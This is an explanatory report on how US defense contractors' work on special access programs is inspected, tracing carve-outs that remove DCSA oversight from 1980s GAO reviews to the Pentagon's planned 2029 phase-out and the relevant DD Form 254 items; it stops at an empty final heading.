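# Carve-Out Contracts in US Special Access Programs: Who Inspects the Contractor When the Defense Security Agency Does Not

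## How classified contracts are inspected and what a carve-out removes

A carve-out is a provision that shifts inspection of a contractor's work on a special access program (SAP) from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) to the military component that runs the program. DCSA is the Pentagon agency that checks how companies protect classified information. A SAP is a classified program with access limits and safeguards beyond those normal for its classification level.

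Suppose a company has two locked rooms in one building. In the first, engineers work on an ordinary Secret contract, such as a radio for Army trucks. In the second, a smaller group works on a special access contract for the Air Force. Before a carve-out, DCSA may inspect both rooms, although its inspectors need access to the Air Force program to enter the second. After a carve-out, DCSA still inspects the first room, but an office chosen by the Air Force inspects the second.

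Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), the component, here the Air Force, appoints a program security officer (PSO) whether or not the contract is carved out. The PSO is a government official who oversees security in particular programs, places or organizations. The carve-out therefore removes the defense security agency from the second room and leaves the Air Force's existing oversight in place.

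### The rules for companies that hold secrets

The US government relies on private companies to design and build much of what it keeps secret. It gives them some classified information, and they create more as they work. For example, test results that reveal a radar's weak spot may be as sensitive as anything in the original order. According to *Industrial Security* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review, foreign entities try to obtain classified information and technology from US industry thousands of times a year. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts, including those of 35 agencies outside the Defense Department.

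In 1993, Executive Order 12829 replaced various federal agencies' industrial security programs with the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), a government-wide system for protecting classified information held by contractors. The order put the Secretary of Defense in charge of running it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence share the oversight of companies. They generally aim to have each company answer to only one of them, because differing procedures are a burden. Each agency may delegate its oversight to a cognizant security office, which for the Defense Department is normally DCSA. A carve-out goes against the aim of this system because it gives one company a second inspector.

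The detailed duties are in 32 CFR Part 117, the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). They apply to any "classified contract", meaning one that a company cannot perform without access to classified information, even if the contract document is unclassified. The duties start with the bid and continue after the work ends. The failures that DCSA finds show most clearly what the duties involve from day to day. Of the 1,032 weaknesses open at contractors in September 2025, GAO traced about 82 percent to five areas of the manual: security procedures, training and briefings, decisions about which employees may see what, reports to the government (such as those on employees' foreign travel) and the security of computer systems. Companies must also run a program against insider threats, meaning employees who might misuse their legitimate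 access.

A company takes on these duties through its contract. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2023) requires the department's components to review each classified contract before award to determine whether the company needs classified information, and to include a standard security clause if it might need it. Components also complete a DD Form 254, which records the contract's classified access, its security rules and who is responsible for inspections.

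The company first needs a facility clearance, the government's determination that it may have access to classified information up to a stated level. For a defense contract, the component requests the clearance through DCSA's database, and DCSA decides whether the company is eligible. If a foreign interest can direct the company's decisions in a way that could expose secrets or harm the classified work, DCSA must first resolve the problem, often through an agreement that limits the foreign owner's influence. The company must also name a security officer, a US citizen on its staff whose personal eligibility is at least as high as the company's.

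Despite its name, a facility clearance applies to a company as an organization. The regulations call it an "entity eligibility determination", and it conveys no authority to store classified material. Agency officials told GAO that roughly 8,000 cleared facilities, more than half of those in the program, keep no classified material on site. Their employees do the classified work at government sites or at other contractors' plants. A carve-out is much narrower in scope than the company's clearance.

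### A normal DCSA review

DCSA checks a cleared company mainly through recurring security reviews. According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, reviewers compare the company's internal procedures with the operating manual and look for gaps in its controls. They examine how an adversary might approach that particular facility and whether the company has countermeasures in place. They also check that the company has fixed any weaknesses found in the previous review, and they give advice. A company that refuses to take part cannot keep its clearance.

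An industrial security representative usually conducts the review, joined by information system specialists if the company processes classified data on its own computers. One representative can review in a day a small office that stores no classified material. A large plant requires a team and more time. DCSA conducts some reviews remotely.

Defense Department guidance sets a baseline of one review every 12 months for facilities that may hold classified material and for those operating under foreign-ownership agreements, and one every 18 months for the rest. DCSA may review a facility earlier or later depending on risk, but it falls well short of the baseline. GAO reports that 9,611 facilities were due for a review in fiscal year 2023, and DCSA completed 3,618 reviews that year. It completed 4,634 in fiscal year 2025, a pace at which reviewing all 12,500 facilities once would take about two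 years and eight months. As of January 2026, officials in the office that supervises DCSA were considering longer intervals between reviews and giving the military departments a larger share of the work.

DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is delayed, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. The agency had been asking for more inspectors, so the estimate deserves some caution, but it is hard to doubt that vulnerabilities increase with delay. Because reviews slip, a carved-out room may lose less than the yearly visit it would get on paper. However, DCSA gives priority to facilities with technologies that foreign adversaries target, so a building with a special access program may well see inspectors more often than the average one.

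Each review ends in one of five ratings: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. DCSA first decides whether the company is in "general conformity", meaning that reviewers found no critical or systemic vulnerabilities and no serious security issues. DCSA's *Intro to the Security Rating Score* sets out the scoring. A company in general conformity starts at 100 points. It earns five more for each criterion it meets on compliance with the manual or management support, and one for each on security awareness or participation in the wider security community. A score of 100 to 130 is satisfactory, 131 to 150 commendable and 151 to 160 superior. A company that met seven five-point criteria and no others would score 135, which is commendable. Too many isolated serious vulnerabilities for a facility of its complexity would cap its score at 130, however many criteria it met.

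A company that is not in general conformity gets a fixed score of 90 (satisfactory), 70 (marginal) or 50 (unsatisfactory), so a company can fail this first test and still be rated satisfactory. DCSA puts 99 percent of facilities in general conformity, but that status depends on what reviewers found at the last review, which for many facilities was some time ago.

After a rating of satisfactory or better, DCSA follows up in writing, within 15 days on vulnerabilities and within 30 days on administrative findings. After a lower rating, inspectors return for a compliance review, which they are supposed to complete within 30 days of an unsatisfactory rating or 120 days of a marginal one. If the company cannot adequately protect classified information, DCSA can invalidate its clearance. This interim measure bars the company from new classified contracts and material while it corrects the problem.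 If the company will not or cannot correct it, DCSA can revoke the clearance.

Between reviews, the agency relies heavily on what contractors tell it. It recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025, and GAO notes that contractors reported most of them. The typical violation was a data spill, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system.

### Special access programs

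Everything so far, including the radio contract in the first room, concerns collateral information, meaning ordinary Confidential, Secret or Top Secret information without special access controls. A special access program adds security measures, and the Federation of American Scientists (2013) lists special eligibility reviews, polygraph tests and cover among them. A Top Secret clearance is not enough to join such a program. Officials must also approve each person by name, after deciding that he or she needs the information and will contribute to the work or its oversight.

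The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows this protection only if a statute requires it, or if collateral security is insufficient and the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional. The Pentagon may not use it solely because a project is important.

The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) defines three types of program. The government admits that an acknowledged program exists but classifies its details, such as the technologies or materials it uses. Even the existence of an unacknowledged program must be kept from people without access. Timber Wind, a project for a nuclear-powered rocket for missile defense, was once unacknowledged. A waived program is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from standard reporting to Congress, so only a few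 committee leaders and staff learn of it.

Whether a program is acknowledged affects how it can be inspected. DCSA can know that an acknowledged program has a second room but lack permission to enter it. If the program is unacknowledged, even the fact that a room needs inspection may reveal something.

### What a carve-out removes and what it leaves

The same 2024 Department of Defense instruction defines a carve-out as a provision that relieves DCSA of its NISP duty "to perform industrial security oversight functions" for a special access program. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve the carve-out, and another office then becomes the cognizant security office for that work. Older documents on carve-outs use DCSA's earlier names, first the Defense Investigative Service and then the Defense Security Service. The agency became DCSA in 2019, when the government merged it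 with two offices that handled background investigations and clearance decisions.

Under this definition, a carve-out relieves DCSA only of inspection, and only for one program. The company still needs its facility clearance, and DCSA still keeps the Defense Department's records of those clearances. DCSA also continues to investigate the backgrounds of people nominated for access to the program and remains responsible for collateral work, even under a contract that also involves the special access program. Because the division is between kinds of information, it can fall within a single contract and is less tidy than a division between two rooms. The component must therefore notify DCSA of the "activities or areas" that the agency may no longer inspect.

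The company's duty to protect the information survives as well. Components must write the special access security rules into their contracts, and the office that replaces DCSA must at least match the operating manual's standards and its frequency of inspection. (These inspections follow rules of their own. The department plans to apply the arrangement to all its special access contracts by July 2029.)

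DCSA also keeps some power over a company whose special access work it cannot inspect. If it invalidates the company's clearance because of failures in the work it does inspect, the company loses its eligibility for new classified contracts generally. DCSA rates security on what it calls a whole-company approach, but after a carve-out the rating excludes the special access work, so an excellent rating is no evidence about the security of that work. Components, in turn, lack some of the information DCSA holds. Officials in the military departments told GAO that they have limited access to DCSA's database and trouble seeing whether the companies on their own contracts comply with the rules. Under the 2025 manual, DCSA shares information about threats and incidents at a facility with the component's counterintelligence staff on request.

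### Security inspection, cost audit and legal review

These inspections, whoever carries them out, check how well the company guards its secrets by examining locks, access lists, training records and computer controls. Auditors, chiefly from the Defense Contract Audit Agency, check whether the government is paying a fair price for the work. The Pentagon's special access central office runs a process that gives auditors enough access to do their jobs without a full briefing on the program. The Navy's A-12 aircraft, a canceled multibillion-dollar special access program, shows why audits are separate, since checking the contractor's safes would not have uncovered its problems. The Federation of American Scientists counts the A-12 among the failures that led to Inspector General audits.

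Officials outside DCSA are responsible for checking that the secret work is lawful and within its approved purpose. The Defense Department's 2024 policy requires its General Counsel to review the plan for a proposed program, before the contractor has done the work. Later, a senior official with oversight authority over the program must ensure that the work stays within its approved scope, and military lawyers must review a capability before commanders can start planning to use it. A contractor could earn a superior security rating while doing work that nobody had authorized. Finding such work was never the job of DCSA's inspectors, so a carve-out removes only the chance that they might have happened to notice it.

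## Choosing between a central inspector and the program's own

Before August 1965, each military service inspected its own contractors, and a company that worked for two of them could answer to two sets of inspectors. The Pentagon then moved nearly all of this work to one central office to end the duplication and inconsistent rules. According to GAO's *Information Security* (1986), the Pentagon let the services keep inspecting contractors on certain special access programs because these programs were few and especially sensitive.

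Carve-outs grew out of that exception. By the early 1980s the programs were still sensitive but had become numerous, and the Pentagon was in effect running two parallel inspection systems. Auditors, a House committee and several official panels spent much of the next decade arguing over whether it should have both.

An agency that inspects every contractor can apply one set of rules, and its inspectors have no stake in any particular program, but it must give some of its staff access to each program's secrets. If the component that owns the program does the inspecting, those secrets stay among fewer people, who already understand the work, but the inspectors answer to the organization that wants the program to succeed. The Congressional Research Service's *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (1989) describes a similar tension in the debate over secret defense spending, between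 people who need information for oversight and people who want to keep it from adversaries.

### GAO's 1983 review

In 1982 GAO, then the General Accounting Office, sent staff to 40 contractors and 20 Defense Department offices and installations in five states. They examined physical security, personnel vetting and the handling of information on special access contracts. GAO published the results in *Further Improvements Needed in Department of Defense Oversight of Special Access (Carve-Out)* (1983).

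GAO (1984) later summarized the findings for the congressional appropriations committees. Security staff at the companies had to follow many special rules on top of the Industrial Security Manual, the standard rulebook of the time. Some contracts had become carve-outs for reasons other than security, and nobody inspected some of the others.

The missing inspections were the most serious finding, since a carve-out should replace one inspector with another. On these contracts, the Defense Investigative Service (DIS), DCSA's predecessor, had stopped inspecting and no one had taken over. GAO did not give the number of missing inspections in its summary, so they may have been rare or common.

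GAO made four sets of recommendations, and the Pentagon's answers varied:

| GAO's recommendation | The Pentagon's response | Final status |
|---|---|---|
| Components report all their carve-outs every year and justify any that they renew or that run for more than a year. The Pentagon's policy office checks that they comply. | Took action | Implemented |
| The Defense Intelligence Agency approves every contractor room for intelligence material, after an analysis of the threat. | Called on-site threat analysis too expensive and offered the agency an oversight role instead | Implemented |
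| DIS inspects the rooms of this kind that the Pentagon sponsors and verifies the documents in them. | Disagreed | Not implemented |
| The Pentagon approves contractors' requests for employees' special access in advance. | Issued instructions and changed its procedures | Implemented |

GAO counted the second recommendation as implemented, which was generous given that the Pentagon had rejected much of it. The Pentagon generally accepted GAO's findings but disagreed with many of its recommendations.

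The Pentagon never accepted the recommendation for inspection by DIS. As listed, the recommendation covered rooms for intelligence material, but in 1986 GAO described it as covering special access contracts in general. GAO repeated this broader version that year, after finding poor control of documents on a special access program at Lockheed. By then the Pentagon had made one concession, requiring each component to inspect its own carve-outs twice a year, as often as DIS usually inspected ordinary classified work.

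### The case for carve-outs

The Pentagon gave six reasons for refusing, and GAO singled out three of them. One was that using DIS inspectors would give more people access than necessary.

The Pentagon formed the Department of Defense Industrial Security Review Committee after James Harper was arrested for alleged espionage involving a defense contractor. In its *Analysis of the Effectiveness of the Department of Defense Industrial Security Program* (1984), the committee replied that thousands of contractor employees already had special access, while DIS had only about 200 industrial inspectors and could limit how many of them received it. The committee cited a GAO figure of 21,250 contractor employees on special access programs outside the intelligence system. Giving every DIS inspector access would have added less than 1 percent to that total.

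The comparison makes the committee's case look slightly stronger than it is. An engineer may know only one program, but an inspector who covers 20 programs knows something about all 20 and would be a much more valuable source for a foreign intelligence service. The committee proposed a "compartmented" team, which would reduce this risk if each inspector saw only some of the programs.

The Pentagon also argued that a program security officer, who knows the program, is better equipped to inspect it than an outside inspector from DIS. This is plausible, because someone who understands a radar will notice that an innocent-looking test schedule reveals its range.

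The evidence against letting a program inspect its own contractors came from *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), the report of the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices. The Secretary of Defense had set up the commission after three retired Navy members and one on active duty were arrested on espionage charges. Contractors told the commission that some special access programs had weaker security than ordinary classified work. The commission attributed this partly to a failure to use the sponsoring agency's own security experts to plan and inspect security. Under a carve-out, inspectors were likely to know the program but not necessarily how to inspect it.

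The third reason was that DIS lacked the staff. It had fewer than 200 inspectors for nearly 14,000 cleared facilities, or about 70 per inspector, and its schedule called for visits every six or nine months.

The Industrial Security Review Committee suspected that there were enough inspectors but that many worked for the programs instead of DIS. Program managers refused to tell it how many of their staff carried out inspections, and it thought the number might exceed DIS's 200. It also learned that about 4 percent of facilities held 95 percent of the classified documents, and it recommended ending routine inspections of dormant facilities, which would have freed some inspectors for other work. In any case, a shortage of inspectors is a reason to hire more, and it is a reason for carve-outs only if it is permanent. DCSA's present backlog of reviews makes a permanent shortage seem more plausible.

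A further argument for excluding DIS applies to unacknowledged programs, where an entry in its files or a visit from its inspectors might reveal that a company works for a certain sponsor. But withholding a contract from DIS did not reliably keep its inspectors away. In its report on the 1984 defense spending bill, which the Industrial Security Review Committee quoted, the House Appropriations Committee observed that DIS generally discovered carve-outs by accident, during its normal inspections. An inspector who already knows what a locked room is for can walk past it instead of asking about it. The need to hide a contract is therefore a good reason to tell very few people at DIS, but a weaker reason to tell none.

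### The case against carve-outs

The main objection to using the program's own inspector is that the inspector answers to the program's sponsor. The Industrial Security Review Committee complained that oversight rested with too few managers, who had "vested interests", and said it knew of no formal schedule for recurring inspections. A serious finding can delay a program and embarrass the people who run it, who may be the inspector's superiors.

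A sponsoring component that has spent billions on a stealthy aircraft has every reason to want good security, since no one loses more if the secret gets out. But it has less reason to want a written record that security was poor, especially while Congress is deciding next year's budget. An outside inspector is useful mainly in such cases, when recording a problem would help protect the secret but hurt the program's reputation.

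The committee had its own interests, since two of its six members, including a co-chairman, came from DIS and none came from a military department. The 1985 commission is harder to discount as self-interested, because its members included senior officers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. It agreed unanimously that special access programs were essential, but still reported that some received less protection than ordinary classified work.

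Besides the neglect of security experts, the commission blamed the practice of leaving prime contractors to make sure that their subcontractors followed the special rules. The Pentagon did not allow this on ordinary classified contracts. The House Appropriations Committee had gone further in its spending report, which found that companies almost unanimously considered carve-outs less secure than standard contracts, sometimes considerably so. Many of these companies worked under both systems and could compare them, but they also disliked the extra paperwork that carve-outs brought, which gave them another reason to criticize the arrangement.

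Critics also objected that the rules were uneven and duplicated. GAO had raised the problem in 1983, and the 1985 commission found no uniformity in the extra measures that components demanded, which placed an undue burden on companies with several programs. A company might have to run two access lists, two training courses and two ways of logging documents in the same building. Some variation is defensible, since a war plan and a new alloy do not need the same protection. But this objection concerns who writes the rules rather than who inspects, since a component could carry out all its own inspections under a standard that all components shared.

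Some carve-outs were also suspected of having little to do with secrecy. The House committee noted that sponsors often awarded these contracts without competition, which let program managers avoid routine procurement bureaucracy. Most of the contracts were classified only Secret, and the background check for access was no stricter than the one for a Defense Department building pass. In a companion review to its 1989 report *Special Access Programs*, GAO found that the department cited a program's sensitivity without showing that normal security would be inadequate.

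A DIS inspector's job did not include determining whether each program was properly established and how it handled its contracts and money. The Industrial Security Review Committee gave that task to the Pentagon's Inspector General, whose special team for these programs began its first audit in August 1984.

### Two panels and the sponsor's veto

The Industrial Security Review Committee recommended that DIS set up a special group of inspectors for special access programs and their carve-outs. Components would hand over inspections to this group "when determined appropriate by the sponsoring component", so the office with the vested interest would decide whether to give them up.

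This result is strange because, in the same report, the committee endorsed a much tougher proposal from the House Appropriations Committee. That proposal would have returned carve-outs outside the intelligence system to central inspection unless the Deputy Under Secretary of Defense for Policy found, case by case, that overriding national security considerations required otherwise. A sponsor would have needed permission to keep its own inspectors under the House proposal, but could keep them without taking any action under the committee's formal recommendation.

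A year later the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices also proposed a cadre of specially cleared DIS inspectors, and it too left any transfer or sharing of inspections to the sponsor. It put more effort into improving the components' own work. It called for:

- a one-time review of every special access program and carve-out, with results by March 31, 1986
- minimum security standards for all such programs
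- inspections twice a year by the sponsoring component's professional security staff, covering subcontractors as well as prime contractors
- annual reports on these inspections to the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

Because both panels made the transfer voluntary, each service decided how much inspection work to give DIS. In 1987 DIS took over full security inspection duties for the Army. The Air Force and the Navy gave it little more than before, according to GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989).

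GAO had done that review at the request of Representative Barbara Boxer, who was concerned about reports of unmonitored growth in secret weapons budgets. Its staff chose about 30 programs for developing and buying weapons, which they considered generally representative, and checked how much oversight each received and whether the services followed Defense Department rules. Many of the findings were favorable. The number of the department's audit and inspection agencies that reviewed special access programs had risen from two in 1978 to eight.

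The Air Force and the Navy, the two services that kept the Defense Investigative Service from inspecting their carve-out contracts, had also failed to send the Deputy Under Secretary for Policy the required annual reports on program security and audits. He oversaw the components' inspections, but without these reports he lacked the information to judge whether the inspections were any good. GAO recommended that he report at least once a year on organizations that broke the rules. The Pentagon preferred to report "as needed", and GAO replied that the long pattern of missing reports showed how poorly this had worked.

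The split between the services could have served as a natural experiment, since the Army was under a central inspector and the other two services relied largely on their own inspectors. But GAO's review measured the amount of oversight, not whether the change made the Army's secrets safer. GAO later reported in *Defense Acquisition* (1992) that oversight of special access programs had increased further.

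### How many carve-outs there were

According to DIS figures in GAO's 1989 review, the number of carve-out contracts grew from 63 in 1971 to 1,061 in 1987. Yet GAO had estimated in 1983 that there were probably several thousand, and in 1986 it believed the number was still rising rapidly. Taken at face value, GAO's earlier estimates and the DIS count suggest a steep fall by 1987, which nobody reported.

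The two figures probably differ because DIS could count only the carve-outs it knew about. It had no role in inspecting them and, as the House committee had found, often learned of them by accident. GAO estimated the total at a time when nobody had a complete list. The 1,061 figure is therefore probably a minimum.

The figures may also cover different contracts. In 1981 Defense Department officials estimated that there were about 900 carve-outs, excluding contracts in the intelligence system. GAO's 1983 review also dealt with rooms for intelligence material, so its estimate may have included some of those contracts. The Army's switch to DIS inspection may have lowered the 1987 count, depending on when that year DIS did the counting. If 900 and 1,061 describe the same kind of contract, the number grew by only about 18 percent in six years, which hardly fits GAO's impression of rapid growth.

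The Pentagon was unsure how many special access programs it had, let alone how many contracts each one involved. Officials first told the Industrial Security Review Committee that there were about 100 programs, then about 200, and the committee suspected that there were far more. As late as 1988, GAO found that the department lacked a clear definition of a special access program and could not determine how many existed. There were probably at least a thousand carve-outs by 1987, and possibly several times as many. The number had certainly grown since 1971, but some of the seventeenfold increase may be contracts that DIS had previously missed.

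### From a common inspector to common rules

The executive order that created the National Industrial Security Program in January 1993 seemed to favor the central inspector. It called for a "single, integrated, cohesive" program and an end to redundant requirements. But carve-outs survived, and the debate shifted from who should inspect to which rules inspectors should apply.

The Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence convened the Joint Security Commission in June 1993 to design a simpler and cheaper security system for the years after the Cold War. Its report, *Redefining Security* (1994), found more than 100 special access programs in the Defense Department, many with numerous subdivisions, and noted that some of the most sensitive were "waived or carved out" from certain kinds of oversight. Each program's manager was free to set its security rules, so companies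 that worked for several managers at once faced inconsistent and often contradictory requirements.

The commission also attributed the 1980s boom in special access programs to officials' loss of confidence in the ordinary classification system. In theory, a Top Secret label protected information whose loss would do exceptionally grave damage, but it did not limit which of the many people with Top Secret clearances could see it. Officials therefore moved more and more information into special access programs, where a manager controlled the access list. If this is right, it helps explain why the Air Force and the Navy held out, since managers who had left the ordinary system because it let in too many people were unlikely to welcome its inspectors.

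The commission proposed replacing Confidential, Secret and Top Secret with a single level of classification and two degrees of protection, each with standard rules. Most special access programs would get the stricter degree of protection. Managers would also have to identify what in their programs needed special protection. One general told the commission that the existing approach was like using 100 players to guard every blade of grass on a baseball field when four could protect home plate.

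Common rules would address the complaints about uneven and duplicated standards without giving any outsider access to a program. But a component's inspector would still work for the component and, even with excellent rules, could be reluctant to report that it had broken them.

Even common rules for special access programs came slowly. In June 1997, staff from the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the government's classification system, interviewed a small number of contractors. The office's *Report on the Implementation of the National Industrial Security Program* (1997) credited a new supplement to the operating manual with making physical security rules for these programs more uniform, but agencies still differed in how they applied and enforced the rules. When the staff asked whether the new system had changed the number of special access programs, the general answer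 was "no change". The office acknowledged that the sample was small and the visit lasted five days. But that March, another government commission had also urged action on the 1994 proposal for a single set of special access standards.

Contractors told the office that DIS inspections had once been hostile and preoccupied with trivial faults, but that DIS representatives now came to help. Some called the relationship a partnership. Companies are likely to prefer a friendly inspector, so their approval does not show that the new reviews caught more problems. It suggests that DIS's independence was also limited, because although DIS had no stake in the program, it now had a cooperative relationship with the contractor to preserve.

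Some officials blamed the slow progress on contractors, who were reluctant to tell agencies that the agencies were breaking the common rules. The Information Security Oversight Office rejected this excuse, because a company that competes for government work will hesitate to complain about its customer. Complaining is harder under a carve-out, because the customer also inspects the contractor.

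## Removing the agency from a program and its contracts

By 2013, a component that wanted to use its own inspectors on a special access program needed approval from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon still requires that approval, but since September 2024 it has also required every component to take over these inspections from DCSA by July 31, 2029. Policy documents specify who inspects special access work in general, and a contract form, DD Form 254, identifies the inspectors for each company.

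### The steps of a carve-out

Removing DCSA from a program takes four steps, which are spread over three documents:

1. The component starts the process. The Department of Defense's 2025 security manual gives this duty to the cognizant authority, the senior official or component head who manages the use of special access protection for the program.
2. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense approves the carve-out. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 instruction on industrial security, DCSA keeps its oversight until one of them does so.
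3. The cognizant authority designates another cognizant security office, as the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction on special access programs requires.
4. The component tells DCSA which activities or areas it may no longer inspect.

These provisions set no order for the last two steps. If the component notifies DCSA in March and the new office starts work in September, nobody inspects the room for six months. A careful component would get the new office to accept the job in writing, with a date for its first inspection, before telling DCSA to stop.

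The cognizant authority both requests the carve-out and picks the replacement, so only the second step requires agreement from someone above the component. The 2024 instruction requires only that the replacement be an office "other than DCSA", which seems to allow the Navy, for instance, to use Air Force inspectors, who would know how special access programs work and have no stake in the Navy's program. But the instruction also requires each cognizant authority to maintain a dedicated staff for security, audit and compliance, so most will presumably use their own people. For components without a special access central office, the Pentagon's own central office acts as the cognizant authority.

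The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs (SAPs)* (2013) assigned the fourth step to the Pentagon's central office, which confirmed to DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, what facilities the Service could no longer inspect. The 2025 manual instead leaves this notice to the components, so DCSA has to assemble its list from several sources.

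### The phase-out of DCSA

Under the 2013 instruction, the Defense Security Service inspected contractors for the whole department unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary had assigned "a specific SAP" to another office. Carve-outs were exceptions granted program by program. The 2023 instruction kept this arrangement and used the agency's new name, DCSA.

The 2024 instruction replaced the 2013 one and reversed it in three paragraphs. Under the first, the Pentagon will phase out DCSA's oversight in July 2029. The second requires all components that use DCSA to designate another office and finish the change by July 2029. The third extends the requirement to all contracts that need access to special access information, but gives no date. Under the 2025 manual, DCSA continues to oversee the special access contracts "currently assigned" to it until responsibility passes to each program's cognizant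 authority, no later than July 31, 2029.

The dated and undated paragraphs would be consistent if new contracts go straight to the component's inspectors and existing ones move over by 2029. The words "currently assigned" fit that reading, but neither document states this explicitly.

Under the old rule, DCSA continued inspecting if a component did nothing. After July 2029, the cognizant authority will be responsible for inspections whether or not it has hired and trained anyone to do them, and DCSA will have no duty to step in.

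It also removes each sponsor's choice of whether to use the central inspector. The panels of the 1980s left that decision to the sponsor, and in 1987 the Army chose the central inspector. The Army could not do the same after July 2029, even if it thought DCSA would do the job better.

Read literally, the first of the three paragraphs would end DCSA's oversight "for the administration of the National Industrial Security Program", which includes ordinary Secret contracts such as the one for Army truck radios as well as special access work. That is very unlikely to be the intention, because the instruction governs only special access programs and the 2025 manual leaves collateral work with DCSA. A separate Department of Defense manual on industrial security contains the procedures for collateral work, which are meant to be as uniform as possible across the agencies that rely on the Pentagon.

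Under the Department of Defense's 2024 policy directive, DCSA will also continue to train special access security staff, including those who replace its inspectors, and to support their certification.

The replacement offices must at least meet the rules in the operating manual, Part 117, not just match DCSA's actual record. DCSA is so far behind schedule that a component could visit less often than required and still match it, while a component that kept to the schedule would visit many companies more often than they are used to.

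### Whether the 2024 instruction approves every carve-out

As Deputy Secretary of Defense, Kathleen Hicks had the power to approve carve-outs, and she signed the 2024 instruction that ordered one for every special access contract. On this view, the instruction is itself a blanket approval, because it would be odd if each component then had to ask her office for permission to follow her order.

The wording gives some support to the opposite view. The same instruction still defines a carve-out as a provision that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has approved. It also ties the phase-out to the "carve-out provision" of the 2023 instruction, which makes DCSA's release depend on such an approval. The 2025 manual tells components to "initiate actions" to replace DCSA, so they evidently still had something to do after Hicks signed. The manual cannot be the missing approval, because an acting under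 secretary signed it.

The 2023 instruction refers to the Pentagon's directive on special access policy for the definition of a carve-out and the rules on approving one. The Pentagon reissued that directive on the same day as the 2024 instruction, and the new version neither defines a carve-out nor describes how to approve one.

The most plausible reading is an inference between the two views: Hicks approved the policy of removing DCSA from all special access programs, but DCSA remains responsible for a contract until the component designates a replacement and gives notice. It is still unclear whether the component also needs a new signature for each program.

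Until the Pentagon clarifies the rule, it is safer for a component to ask for the signature. Asking unnecessarily will take some time, but DCSA keeps inspecting in the meantime. A component that wrongly assumes it has approval may shut out the only office with the authority to inspect.

### Reasons, reactions and progress

Neither the 2024 instruction nor the 2025 manual explains the transfer in the passage that orders it. The most likely origin is a wider reform of special access programs, since the 2024 instruction incorporates parts of the Deputy Secretary's July 2023 memorandum on that reform. The accompanying directive calls for a uniform structure that makes it easier for people with access to share information. DCSA's shortage of inspectors may also have contributed. Both explanations are guesses, and the first is incomplete because a uniform structure does not obviously require several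 inspecting offices instead of one.

Contractors and officials discuss such changes on an advisory committee for the National Industrial Security Program. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Report* (2024), the contractors' spokesman asked in November 2024 about the status of the draft special access manual. The Pentagon replied that the draft was in its second round of coordination and a priority for Pentagon leaders. The manual took effect two months later.

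Contractors later complained about inconsistency. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Public Meeting Report* (2025) records that in May 2025 a contractor representative asked for standard compliance dates for special access facilities, "especially from the military departments". The office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in March 2026 another contractor representative said companies were getting conflicting directions from individual representatives about how to destroy computer equipment from special access programs. A Pentagon official suggested raising the problem at a security conference that spring. The minutes do not mention the 2029 transfer.

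The request about compliance dates is a reason to worry about the transfer, because it names the military departments, which will soon inspect more of this work. But DCSA is not always consistent either. At the March 2026 meeting, its representative acknowledged contractors' list of regional inconsistencies. A year earlier, a contractor had complained that DCSA's inspectors treated recommendations as requirements.

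It is unclear how many contracts the components have taken over so far. The rules for the work that DCSA keeps are also changing. In March 2026 the Pentagon announced a one-month review of both volumes of its industrial security manual. The Pentagon sometimes amends its issuances between editions, as it did with the 2013 instruction, so a component should check the current text before relying on a provision from 2024 or 2025.

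### The carve-out on DD Form 254

The Department of Defense's *Instructions for Completing DD Form 254* (2018) explain the form's 18 items. They predate the phase-out and still note that some programs leave inspections with DCSA.

If the company needs special access information, the official who fills in the form checks item 10f, marks item 14 "Yes" because the program adds security rules to those in the operating manual, and completes item 15, on inspections. A "Yes" in item 15 means that the contractor will do the work at its own facility without DCSA inspection, and the entry names the office that will inspect instead. If DCSA keeps the special access inspections, the official notes this in item 13 instead, and the program must brief DCSA's inspector before he or she sees any of the material.

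Items 6c and 8c both list the cognizant security office. For a contractor's facility, that is DCSA even when the contract is a carve-out, because DCSA still oversees the company's facility clearance. Someone who looked only at item 6c would wrongly conclude that DCSA inspects everything.

The form could give away secrets. Under the 2024 instruction, officials mark new forms for acknowledged programs as controlled unclassified information, a label for sensitive but unclassified material, and process them through a shared database for classified contracts. They put the sensitive details in a separate classified addendum. There are exceptions for companies that work under formal cover, and the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security can order others.

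Under the 2025 manual, the addendum lists the contract's dates and the identifiers of the programs involved. The contractor may not have access to any program missing from that list. The form's instructions advise against entering contract dates on the form, because someone may later change the dates in one place and forget the other. Listing dates in the addendum creates the same risk, so whoever extends a contract should check that the addendum still matches it.

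The contracting officer's representative starts the form and passes it to the program security officer (PSO), who completes it and submits it to the database. For a prime contract, which is one directly with the government, the contracting officer, the representative and the PSO all sign. The form then becomes a material term of the contract, so a company that turns away the inspectors named in item 15 is probably in breach.

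Officials and companies often make mistakes on DD Form 254. In November 2024 DCSA told the advisory committee that the most common reason it rejected companies' applications for facility clearances, at 73 percent, was missing or incorrect information on the form. That figure covers clearance applications rather than carve-outs, but since mistakes are so common elsewhere on the form, item 15 probably has some too.

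### An invented contract

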